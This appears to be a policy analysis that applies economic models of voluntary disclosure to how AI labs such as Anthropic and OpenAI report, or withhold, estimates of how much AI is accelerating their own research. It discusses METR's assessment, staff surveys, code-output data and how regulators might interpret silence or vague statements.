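A silent lab can publish its figure later, but it can't take the figure back once it has published. In a summary of the 2011 paper, Acharya compares staying silent to holding an option. Suppose a study of the whole industry is due next month, and is equally likely to leave the regulator's estimate of a silent lab at 1.6 or at 2.6. If a lab at 2.1 publishes now, the regulator's estimate will be 2.1 in both months. If the lab waits, the estimate will be 2.17 this month. Next month it will be 1.6 if the study is reassuring, or 2.1 if the study is alarming and the lab publishes. The expected average over the two months is 2.01, which is lower than 2.1, so the lab waits. With no study due, it would have published at once.

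These estimates would change as the regulator came to expect labs to wait. Acharya and colleagues account for this, as a full solution must, and still find that firms delay. There can even be a period before public news when no firm volunteers anything. Silence just before a big outside report is therefore weaker evidence of a bad figure than silence when no such report is due.

If no outside news is expected, a lab's silence tends to look worse each year, because it becomes less believable that the lab has no figure. Suppose each lab without a figure has a 50% chance of obtaining one each year, and that its acceleration factor stays the same. The probability that a lab has a figure is 0.5 after one year, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and the regulator's estimate of a silent lab's factor rises from 2.17 to 2.33 to 2.48. A lab that measured itself at 2.4 in the first year stays silent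 for two years and publishes in the third, when the estimate for silent labs exceeds its own figure.

But this assumes that a figure stays accurate. If acceleration changes quickly, last year's measurement is a poor guide to this year's rate, and a lab can claim with some justification that it has no current figure. The probability that the lab is informed then need not rise with time.

A late disclosure can deserve as much trust from regulators as an early one, or more. *Not only what but also when* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a manager who may learn two facts about the firm, each with the same probability in each of two periods. The market can't see when the manager learned them, and the timing is unrelated to how good they are. If the manager ends up disclosing only one fact, the market responds at least as favorably, and sometimes more favorably, when the disclosure came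 in the second period.

Suppose a lab might obtain one acceleration estimate from its staff surveys and another from its models' test scores, and it publishes only the survey estimate. The regulator cannot tell whether the lab has no test-score estimate or has one high enough to be worth hiding.

If the lab published in the spring, any test-score estimate it withheld could be anywhere from mildly to extremely bad. If it published in the autumn, it stayed silent in the spring. Any test-score estimate it already had then must have been extremely bad, because the lab would have published a mildly bad one. The regulator might therefore think worse of the lab, but extremely bad estimates are rarer than bad ones in general, so autumn publication also makes it more likely that the lab has no test-score estimate.

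Guttman and colleagues prove that this second effect always outweighs the first in equilibria that treat the two facts symmetrically and in which the regulator responds more favorably to a better disclosure. The late date rules out some mildly bad estimates, all worse than the regulator's average guess about the missing figure, so removing them improves that average.

They also find that managers disclose more readily in the first period when they care more about that period's share price, for example because they are about to issue shares. A lab that expects a regulatory decision soon has a similar reason to publish early, while a lab that expects no decision can wait for further results. A regulator might therefore get more figures by having a decision pending.

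### Audiences that expect more evidence

Jung and Kwon observed that raising *p* makes the audience's response to silence harsher. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, extends this to cases where the informed party may hold many pieces of evidence and can show any selection that the rules allow. If the audience comes to expect more evidence, it responds less favourably to every message, and this holds whatever the audience's preferences and whatever evidence the informed party actually has. (Rappoport looks at the equilibrium that is best for the audience, since these games can have several.)

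Rappoport connects the result with what criminologists call the CSI effect, after the television series: jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence. They know what evidence the prosecutor could have brought, and they count its absence against the case. Likewise, an official who has worked inside a lab and knows which dashboards it keeps will think worse of a thin report than an official who hasn't.

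The regulator "expects more evidence" if, whenever one type of lab could pass for another by withholding figures, the type with more figures becomes more likely relative to the other. When a lab can have at most one figure, this just means a higher *p*. When it can have two, a higher average number of figures is not enough. Suppose the regulator learns that fewer labs than it thought have no figure, more have exactly one, and the same number have two. The average rises and silence looks worse, but a lab that publishes one figure may look better because it is less likely to be hiding a second.

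The converse of the theorem also holds. If one set of beliefs about a lab's evidence is worse for the lab in every case than another, the audience must expect more evidence, in this sense, under the first. So a lab that can influence its audience's beliefs would like to seem poorly informed. Rappoport mentions that a firm can acquire a reputation for keeping detailed records, which raises expectations of it. Similarly, a lab that announces a programme for measuring acceleration raises its *p*, and the regulator will read its later silences more harshly than those of a rival that never mentioned measurement. A lab that foresees this might prefer not to announce the programme, or not to measure.

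The regulator might do better by talking to labs before they have finished measuring. Rappoport studies this question for an investor and an entrepreneur who gathers evidence gradually. Early talks help no investor if the final evidence always reveals the steps that led to it, as when test results for a prototype show that the prototype was built first. Otherwise, early talks would help some investors. Acceleration may well fall into the second case, because a lab can gather the same surveys, logs and test scores in several orders.

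### Doubt about how good the lab's knowledge is

A regulator that is unsure of the facts, and also unsure what the lab knows about them, faces what economists call second-order uncertainty. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016) illustrates this with Alberto Gonzales, then US Attorney General, who told a Senate hearing in 2007 64 times in four hours that he could not recall the answer. Senators who thought highly of his memory were perplexed, but they couldn't establish what he remembered.

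In their model, a lab's claim to have no figure is cheap talk, so the regulator learns no more from it than from silence. They also explain why watching a lab closely may not reveal whether it has a figure. In their example, a seller tests a product, and the test usually reveals the quality but is sometimes inconclusive. Even if buyers know the test took place, a seller with a bad result can still claim it was inconclusive. Measurements of acceleration are often inconclusive, so a regulator could know that a lab had run a large study and still have real doubt about whether the study had produced a figure.

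As long as the regulator cannot tell whether a lab has a figure, full disclosure is never an equilibrium, but which figures the lab withholds depends on what it wants. In the 2017 version of their paper, Hummel and colleagues find that managers who only want a high share price withhold extremely bad news and disclose moderately bad news, while managers whose interests roughly match those of investors do the reverse.

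Suppose a lab accepts that faster labs need stricter rules, and only wants the regulator to treat it as 0.2 slower than it is. With *p* at 0.5, the regulator estimates a silent lab at 2.04. A lab at 3.0 wants an estimate of 2.8. Publishing misses this by 0.2 and silence misses it by 0.76, so the lab publishes. A lab at 2.2 wants an estimate of 2.0, so it stays silent and gets 2.04. In this equilibrium, labs between 2.04 and 2.44 stay silent and the fastest labs publish.

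So the same silence could point to a lab at 2.2 or a lab at 2.9, depending on how far the lab shares the regulator's concerns. Frontier labs say they worry about runaway acceleration, and a sincere one might report an extreme figure because it was extreme. But the lab's concerns have to match the regulator's closely. If labs want the regulator's estimate to be more than about 0.4 below their true figure, every lab that has a figure above 2.17 stays silent, just as it would if it cared only about looking slow. A regulator also can't check whether a lab is sincere any more easily than it can check whether the lab has a figure.

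Even an informed lab is unlikely to know its acceleration factor exactly. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski show that the model still holds if one replaces the true value with the audience's best estimate after seeing the noisy figure. Suppose the regulator trusts labs' measurements only enough to move its estimate halfway from 2.0 to the published figure. It then estimates 2.5 when a lab publishes 3.0, and 1.5 when a lab publishes 1.0. At *p* = 0.5, its estimate for a silent lab falls from 2.17 to 2.09, while the share of informed labs that withhold stays at 41%. Poor measurement therefore makes both disclosure and silence less informative to the regulator, but does not make labs disclose more often.

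This works when labs either know their exact figure or have none, and must either publish it or stay silent. A real lab might know only that its factor is between 1.5 and 2.5, and might publish only that it is below 2.5. *Truthful Communication Prior to a Sale*, a preliminary draft by Bertomeu, examines sellers who observe ranges and can disclose ranges. Two standard conclusions then no longer hold in general: that the informed party withholds bad news, and that it communicates less when it is less likely to be informed. For labs like these, the table above is a guide to how much they can hide by staying silent, but a regulator could not rely on it to identify which labs are hiding something.

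## What do labs know about their own acceleration, and what have they published?

How a regulator should read a lab's silence depends on *p*, the probability that the lab has a figure for its acceleration, which in turn depends on what labs measure. Anthropic and OpenAI both released a good deal of data about this in 2026. Judging by that data, a lab may well not know its exact acceleration factor, but it very likely knows whether AI has sped up its research at all.

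### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered. The list includes scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future one and "AI speedup analyses", so Anthropic had evidently studied its own acceleration.

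The main result uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to put scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. Anthropic's version, AECI, includes some internal tests, so outsiders can't recompute it from public data. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

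That interval covers only the statistical noise in one way of doing the analysis. Other ways gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, and it offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores could be the misleading ones. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

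This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a checkable answer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out this qualification when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that nobody knows how well the finding carries over to messier work. It adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to its unreleased models, so for those models METR worked from Anthropic's records.

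Treating a doubling in the growth of an index as a doubling in the rate of progress also requires assuming that a rise from 150 to 160 is as much progress as a rise from 140 to 150. A lab that disliked the result could dispute this assumption in good faith.

### A steeper trend or a single jump

The estimate depends heavily on when one thinks the trend changed, as Anthropic showed in April 2026 when it released its model Claude Mythos Preview. If the trend changed with the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, growth on the index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second calculation has very little data after the change, so it depends mostly on Mythos Preview's score. Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6, which had come out only two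 months before, and a gain of that size took about six months at the old rate.

Mowshowitz thinks the public models could validly be read as showing a one-off leap at Mythos, after which progress went on as before, but that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well.

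A regulator would care about the difference between a one-time jump and a steeper trend, because a steeper trend keeps adding to the lab's lead over its old path every month. No one could have told the two apart from the public scores alone, but someone at Anthropic could at least have narrowed it down. Anthropic therefore had the kind of private information that disclosure theory is about, and it didn't need a special study to get it, because labs test their own models anyway.

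### How much of the speedup comes from AI

Anthropic's policy and most regulators' worries depend on both the size of a speedup and whether AI caused it. METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the first part of the speedup, in late 2025.

AI progress has nearly doubled its pace once before, which is a reason for caution. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the best score on the public index began to grow 90% faster. That roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with labs' growing use of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of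 four measures but couldn't determine a precise rate, because several curves fitted the data about equally well. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration.

AI can't have been responsible for much of the 2024 change. Respondents to METR's survey put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.3x as late as March 2025, and by the square-root formula given earlier, an uplift of 1.3 raises a lab's overall pace by about 7%. A doubling in the growth of an index is therefore something that a new training method can produce without any help from automated researchers. (The same 7% suggests that AI's early contribution doesn't distort METR's baseline much.)

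METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI after allowing for compute, but that argument is about the compute researchers use to try out ideas before the main training run. Both could therefore be right about compute. They can't both be right about AI's share of the acceleration unless one of them credits AI with the extra chips that a lab buys because AI has made its researchers faster. A lab could know exactly how many chips it bought and still not know whether to credit the extra ones to AI.

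METR reports that much of the evidence it saw but Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. They all had the same data, so at least some of the disagreement would remain if Anthropic published everything.

### Why asking the staff doesn't settle it

Anthropic has also repeatedly asked people how much faster they work, which seems simpler than fitting lines to an index. The Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic's published account of the model's abilities and risks, included a survey of heavy users, who reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean of over 3x. More recent informal reports of about 12x would imply an acceleration factor of 2.2 by the same square-root formula, but if the true uplift were 4x, the factor would be 1.5. The estimate therefore depends a lot on how well people judge their own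 speed.

A commenter in *wunan's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, didn't believe the Opus 4.5 numbers and cited a trial that METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

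Those developers thought they were working at 1.25 times their usual speed when they were really at 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, 12x would really be 8x, and the acceleration factor would be 1.9 instead of 2.2. The error need not stay the same as tools improve, and it might be much larger now, but it would have to be a factor of 12 for a reported 12x to mean no speedup at all.

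The tools in the trial are also long out of date. METR reported newer data in its *February 2026 progress report*. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took about 4% less. METR believed the real gain was probably bigger, because many developers kept out of the experiment certain tasks they had become unwilling to do without AI. This makes it harder to settle the matter with a better trial, because people who will agree to work without AI become harder to find as it gets more useful.

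METR (2026) criticized a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report to help argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence and thought the report's own evidence was inadequate.

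In the survey for Mythos Preview, four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. With so few respondents, the share of all research staff who would agree could be anywhere from under 10% to nearly half, even if the 18 were a random sample.

### What can one learn from eight times as much code?

Counting output avoids the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic reports that Mythos increased the lines of code its staff merge into the company's shared codebase by a factor of 8. METR (2026) comments that code production is hard to relate to research productivity, since nobody knows how valuable the extra lines are.

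Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate uplift from this number anyway, on the assumption that people won't write code they can't use. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day coding and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and reading results, and each experiment needs a fixed amount of both. If AI made coding instant, the researcher could spend the whole day on everything else and run twice as many experiments. That would take twice as much code, and there would be no reason to write more. Since code output actually rose eightfold, the rest of the job can't have been a strict bottleneck, and researchers must have found ways to replace other work with code.

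The extra code might instead be worth little. A reply to Kwa suggests that a team might now build and test far more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before, so it would write much more code and make little more progress. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions and the conclusion. The eightfold rise in code is a precise, public figure, but specialists still can't agree on what it means for uplift, let alone for the acceleration factor.

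### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI has published more about its researchers' daily use of AI than any figure for its overall acceleration. OpenAI's September 2026 report announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and backed this up with internal data. Fortune (2026) found the picture "unusually granular". A second report followed in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives some of its results, including the last row of this table:

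| What OpenAI measured | Result | What one would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Daily spending on coding agents, mid-August | Over $600 for the median researcher, over $7,000 for the top tenth | What the work was worth |
| Agents' running time, mid-August | 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work | How an agent's hour compares with a person's |
| Experiments per active experimenter | In August, the highest since tracking began in January 2025 | How much is due to extra compute |
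| Successful tasks of four to eight hours, over six months | More than half needed human intervention | How much time the intervention took |
| Tasks of two to four hours, November | Agents completed 46% without help | How much those tasks matter to progress |

The second row seems the closest to a measure of research labour. If an agent's day were worth a human day, OpenAI's total research labour would be 4.1 times what its people alone supply, and the square-root formula would give an acceleration factor of 1.5. The factor would be 1.07 if an agent's day were worth a tenth of a human day, and 2.1 if it were worth three human days. All three factors also depend on compute having stayed on its old path, and OpenAI notes that its compute has grown significantly since 2025.

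An AI classifier decided whether each session had succeeded, and OpenAI's success rates leave out the sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If hard or vague tasks are more likely to have uncertain outcomes, leaving them out makes the agents look better than they are. The results also vary greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. A lab needs both kinds of work, so an average over all tasks hides where people still slow the research.

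OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It also offers anecdotal evidence for its general impression that progress has sped up. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

But OpenAI has more than scattered indicators. One of the outputs it measures in the November report is an index called OpenAI ECI, evidently its counterpart to AECI. Anyone with such an index and the dates of the models can compare recent growth with earlier growth, which is the main calculation METR did at Anthropic. OpenAI also keeps detailed records of its compute. After it tightened security around its Astra model in August, it reported that the model's share of chips fell by 59.2% in a week while other models' use of them rose by 17.2%. Records this detailed give OpenAI much of what it would need to separate the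 effect of AI from the effect of more hardware.

### Google and the labs that publish less

Google has begun to release similar data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's November report and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to estimate the longest task, measured by the time a person would take, that AI can do inside each company with an 80% chance of success. Naam says that extrapolating from METR's benchmarks predicts 26.7 hours for the best models, which is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes).

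The 12-minute and 9-minute figures seem hard to reconcile with a lab going at twice its former speed, but they measure how reliably AI works alone, and a lab could speed up a good deal with agents that constantly need help. An 80% success rate is also a high bar for real requests, many of which are vague or depend on things the agent can't see. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of tasks that take a person two to four hours, so their success rate evidently falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. An agent that fails at one in five short tasks can still save a lot of time if someone notices the failures quickly.

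A regulator therefore can't get an acceleration factor from Google's data, and the low numbers don't show that Google's factor is near 1.0. The data do show that Google records what its staff ask agents to do and how often the agents succeed. Naam thinks OpenAI has set the standard for transparency and Google appears to be following it, while Anthropic has so far released less detailed and lower-quality data. But Anthropic would come first, thanks to METR, if the labs were ranked by who had allowed the best estimate of the acceleration factor.

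Naam wants other AI companies to join a "race to the top" in publishing. If Meta, xAI or a leading Chinese developer has released nothing comparable, a regulator should consider how likely that company is to have such data before inferring anything from its silence. Any lab that sells coding agents has logs of its own staff using them, and every lab tests its models before release. But some labs may not have done the work of turning those records into an estimate of their own acceleration.

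### What a lab can plausibly say it doesn't know

A single value of *p* is too crude for this evidence, because a lab may be informed about one question and not about another.

If the regulator asks for the acceleration factor to the nearest tenth, any lab can credibly say it doesn't know. METR spent eleven weeks on the question, with more access than a regulator is likely to get soon, and estimated a range from 1.1 to 2.9. Measurement may also be getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A lab that has exhausted its old tests has to write new ones, which lack scores from older models for comparison.

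If the regulator instead asks whether the lab has passed a doubling, ignorance is still believable, though a lab will usually have a view. METR's interval for Anthropic has 2.0 well inside it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said only that it was plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who also works at METR, concluded from the later assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report contained the company's own central estimate, which was just below 2.

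A frontier lab can hardly claim to have no idea whether AI is speeding up its progress. METR's estimates for Anthropic were all above 1.0, and so were the staff reports, even after a generous discount. OpenAI says its findings fit the broader impression of many of its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Labs have also been watching for acceleration for some time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, a suite of research tests and the staff survey among the non-public evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 report.

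A lab counts as informed, as defined earlier, only if it has a figure that the regulator can check. Staff members' belief that work is going faster doesn't count, and neither does an index that includes secret tests, unless an outsider such as METR can examine it. But METR has shown that an outsider can check such evidence and publish a conclusion. A lab that has the records and won't let anyone see them has therefore chosen to keep its figure uncheckable, and a regulator needn't treat it like a lab that has no records.

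The regulator has to choose a value for *p*, the probability that a lab has an estimate of its own acceleration, though any value is a guess. If a rough estimate like METR's counts, with an interval more than one point wide, *p* = 0.9 seems reasonable for a lab that maintains a capability index and detailed logs. For a frontier lab known only to use its own agents, 0.5 might be fair. If all acceleration factors from 1.0 to 3.0 are equally likely, the regulator's estimate after silence would be 2.52 for the first lab and 2.17 for the second. The regulator should raise its estimate by less than this in both cases, because even an informed lab's figure would be so imprecise.

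### Does one lab's figure make another's silence harder to excuse?

METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, just over half a year of one person's time, which is a trivial cost for a company that spends billions on chips. Once one lab has let someone do the calculation, others can't easily say that it is impossible or too expensive, so the regulator's *p* should rise for all of them. If *p* rose from 0.25 to 0.75, the estimate for a silent lab would rise from 2.07 to 2.33, even if no one had learned anything about that lab in particular.

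The published figure also changes what the regulator expects of other labs. Suppose that after seeing 1.9 for Anthropic, the regulator thinks a comparable lab could be anywhere between 1.4 and 2.4. A lab that had measured itself at 1.5 would then have a strong reason to publish, since the regulator would otherwise put it at about 2. At *p* = 0.75, every informed lab below 2.07 should publish. If months pass and no lab publishes a low figure, the regulator can start to suspect either that there are few low figures or that few labs have a figure.

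A silent lab could reply that Anthropic is unusual, perhaps because its models are further ahead, and the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers gives this some support. It could also cite METR's own uncertainty and question the use of another range from 1.1 to 2.9. Given the published work, a lab has some excuse for lacking a precise figure, but no longer for having no figure at all.

Differences in how labs measure acceleration give them another excuse not to disclose it. Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026), an AFP story, reports that the two companies disagree on what to measure and on the threshold at which to slow down. A lab that tracks agents' success rates, for example, can truthfully say that it has no acceleration factor. To rule out this excuse, the regulator would have to ask for a specific measure that the lab demonstrably keeps.

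Disclosure matters little for labs that release every model they build, because anyone can calculate how fast their scores on the public index are growing. The regulator depends on it mainly for labs with strong unreleased models. Which reading of the trend is right can depend on those models' scores, as it did in the argument about Mythos.

Acharya and colleagues showed that bad news about an industry can lead firms to release figures they had been withholding. OpenAI's November report came out 13 days after METR's, but the dates are no evidence that METR's report prompted it. OpenAI had published its first report two months before METR's, and had said then that it planned to continue being transparent about its progress.

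### High figures that labs chose to publish

In the simple model, informed labs publish low acceleration factors and hide high ones. Anthropic seems to have done the reverse. Mowshowitz lists three successive estimates from a few weeks in the autumn: at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7x in the card for a Haiku model, and 1.9x from METR. Anthropic could have avoided the last estimate by not inviting METR in. OpenAI voluntarily published figures showing a steep rise in agent use, and called for a rule that would require it and other companies to track their progress publicly.

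Whether this contradicts the theory depends on what the audience believed beforehand. If a regulator thought every value from 1.0 to 3.0 equally likely, as in the examples so far, 1.9 would be better than the average, and a lab with that figure should publish it however low *p* is. But many informed people expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, and that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration.

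A regulator who thought all values from 1.0 to 2.0 equally likely would have estimated 1.5 before anyone published. Faced with that regulator, a self-interested lab at 1.9 would do better to stay silent unless *p* were above about 0.99. So for an audience like this, which seems closer to the one Anthropic actually had, publication is a real problem for the simple model.

Anthropic's policy, however, already committed it to judging whether its rate of progress had doubled, and it had published reports on the subject since February. If it had suddenly stopped, people would have drawn their own conclusions. It may also share enough of a regulator's concern to want a high figure known, like the sincere lab in the model by Hummel and colleagues, or it may care about other audiences who regard fast progress as good news. Each of these explanations would produce the same published numbers, so we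 can't tell from the numbers which is right.

They also come from a lab whose figure was around 2. A lab at 2.8 would have far more to lose by publishing, and the model predicts that it would stay silent under almost any assumptions about *p*. Anthropic's decision to publish at 1.9 is therefore weak evidence about what a much faster lab would do, including Anthropic itself a year from now.

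## Can a lab publish something true and still hide the bad news?

A lab can hide bad news without writing anything false by choosing which measurements to show, how precisely to state them and which question to answer. This report has so far assumed that a lab either publishes its acceleration factor or keeps quiet. In practice, labs publish hundreds of pages of system cards, risk reports and charts and withhold other material, so a regulator mostly has to interpret partial or vague disclosures.

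### Showing only the mild indicators

In *News Management and the Value of Firms* (1994) and *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (2003), the economist Hyun Song Shin studied audiences that don't know how many facts a firm has. In the later paper, a firm runs many projects, and by the reporting date its manager has learned how some turned out. Investors can't tell a failed project from one still under way, so the manager announces the successes and leaves out the failures.

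A lab could do the same with three indicators: a staff survey, the trend in its models' test scores, and a log of how much research AI agents do. Suppose each is equally likely to be mild or alarming. A lab with three mild indicators has an acceleration factor of 1.4, and each alarming one adds 0.4, up to 2.6. (Real indicators don't add up this neatly.) There is a 50% chance that the lab has measured any given indicator, and the regulator can't tell which ones it has measured.

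The lab publishes its mild results and omits the alarming ones, and the regulator expects this. Half of all labs never measured a given indicator, and another quarter measured it and hid an alarming result, so a missing indicator has a 2/3 chance of being alarming. The regulator therefore adds about 0.27 to its estimate for each missing indicator. Publishing an alarming result would add 0.4, so the lab does better to leave it out.

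| Mild indicators published | Regulator's estimate | True factor if the lab is hiding the rest | Average factor if it never measured the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Suppose a lab has one mild and two alarming results and publishes only the mild one. Its research has accelerated by a factor of 2.2, but the regulator estimates 1.93, which is less than a doubling. If the regulator knew that the lab had measured all three, it would infer that both missing results were alarming and correctly estimate 2.2.

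This regulator knows how many indicators there are, but others may not. If a lab tracks ten and publishes the mildest three, a regulator that has heard only of those three won't notice a gap. A visible redaction is much more informative. METR's assessment of Anthropic includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and an earlier Anthropic risk report lists "[Appendix redacted]" in its contents. A regulator that sees such a mark knows that the lab withheld something, but not why.

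The choice of indicator can greatly affect how large an advance a single model appears to be. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers Model 2, an unreleased model that the company's staff use heavily. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, the company's capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

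A lab that only wanted to look slow would have published the first result and not the second. Anthropic published both, and Mowshowitz credits it for revealing alarming things it didn't have to disclose, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". That condition matters because, in the model by Hummel and colleagues, managers who care only about their share price also disclose moderately bad news while withholding the worst.

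### How fast labs can hide behind a threshold

Unraveling also requires that a lab is treated better whenever the regulator's estimate of its factor falls. Suppose instead that the regulator intervenes only when its estimate exceeds 2.0. Labs' factors are spread evenly from 1.0 to 2.6, every lab has a figure it could publish, and the regulator knows this. If all the labs stay silent, the regulator estimates each one's factor at 1.8 and leaves them all alone. No lab can do better by publishing, so they can all keep silent, and the 37.5% of labs with factors above 2.0 avoid intervention.

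Fast labs can avoid intervention by staying silent only if enough slow labs stay silent too. A lab at 1.1 neither gains nor loses by publishing, so it might publish if it cared even slightly about its reputation for openness. If every lab below 1.4 published (a quarter of the total), the silent labs would average 2.0. If any more slow labs published, that average would exceed the threshold, and then all the other labs below 2.0 would publish to avoid intervention.

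If factors run from 1.0 to 3.4, silence doesn't work because the average is 2.2, above the regulator's threshold of 2.0. A vague statement can work instead. Every lab below 3.0 can truthfully certify that its factor is "below 3.0", and if they all do, their average is exactly 2.0 and the regulator doesn't step in. It acts only against the 17% of labs above 3.0, which can't make the statement. With exact figures, it would have acted against 58%. The labs between 2.0 and 3.0 avoid action by publishing something true that the regulator can check.

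In another equilibrium, labs expect the regulator to read "below 3.0" sceptically, as 3.0. Any lab below 2.0, such as one at 1.5, would then face intervention if it made the vague statement, so it publishes its exact figure. Labs above 2.0 face intervention whatever they publish, so they have no reason to change what they do. The regulator's suspicion is reasonable, because no lab below 2.0 would have reason to be vague.

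The labs and the rule are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how labs expect the regulator to read a vague statement. If the regulator has let such statements pass before, slow labs will probably keep making them, which makes it reasonable to let them pass again. If the regulator is known to be suspicious of vague statements, slow labs give exact figures, so the regulator is right to suspect the labs that stay vague.

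Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, study this kind of game in general. In one of their examples, a seller's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a buyer will take the seller's most profitable offer only if expected quality is at least 3/4. Every seller above 1/2 can prove only that its quality is above 1/2. The average quality of these sellers is 3/4, so the buyer accepts, even from sellers at 0.6, whose offer she would reject if she knew their quality. The paper finds that the same setting can also support full disclosure, as well as every level of seller profit between these two outcomes.

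In the equilibrium that is best for the seller, the group's average is only just good enough, as it is for the labs below 3.0. This makes the arrangement fragile, because if labs between 1.0 and 1.1 published exact figures, the remaining labs in the group would average 2.05 and the regulator would step in. A tighter statement, such as "below 2.8", leaves some margin. Labs that certify it average 1.9, and those up to 1.2 could drop out without pushing the average of the rest above 2.0.

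A rule with a single threshold favours the informed party about as much as any rule can. Shishkin and colleagues build on a result by Titova and Zhang (2025), which implies that when the audience has only two responses, the informed party can do as well as if it had committed to a disclosure policy of its own choosing. With three responses, this is sometimes still true. In other cases, some sellers whom the ideal policy would put in the middle group would rather prove their exact quality, so the policy fails. If the audience can adjust its response continuously, as Milgrom assumed, full unraveling returns.

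With three possible responses, sellers can also be vague in a way that groups high quality with low but leaves out the quality in between. If the middle response is worth half as much to the seller as the best one, the most profitable arrangement groups sellers whose quality is above 11/16 with those between 1/4 and 5/16, while sellers between these two ranges get the middle response. Sellers between 1/4 and 5/16 are therefore treated better than those between 5/16 and 11/16, whose quality is higher. A lab is unlikely to announce that its acceleration factor is either very low or fairly high, but it could get the same effect by publishing an indicator that looks alike in both cases.

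### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling, so what it says about being above or below a factor of 2 is especially important. According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below 2 but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

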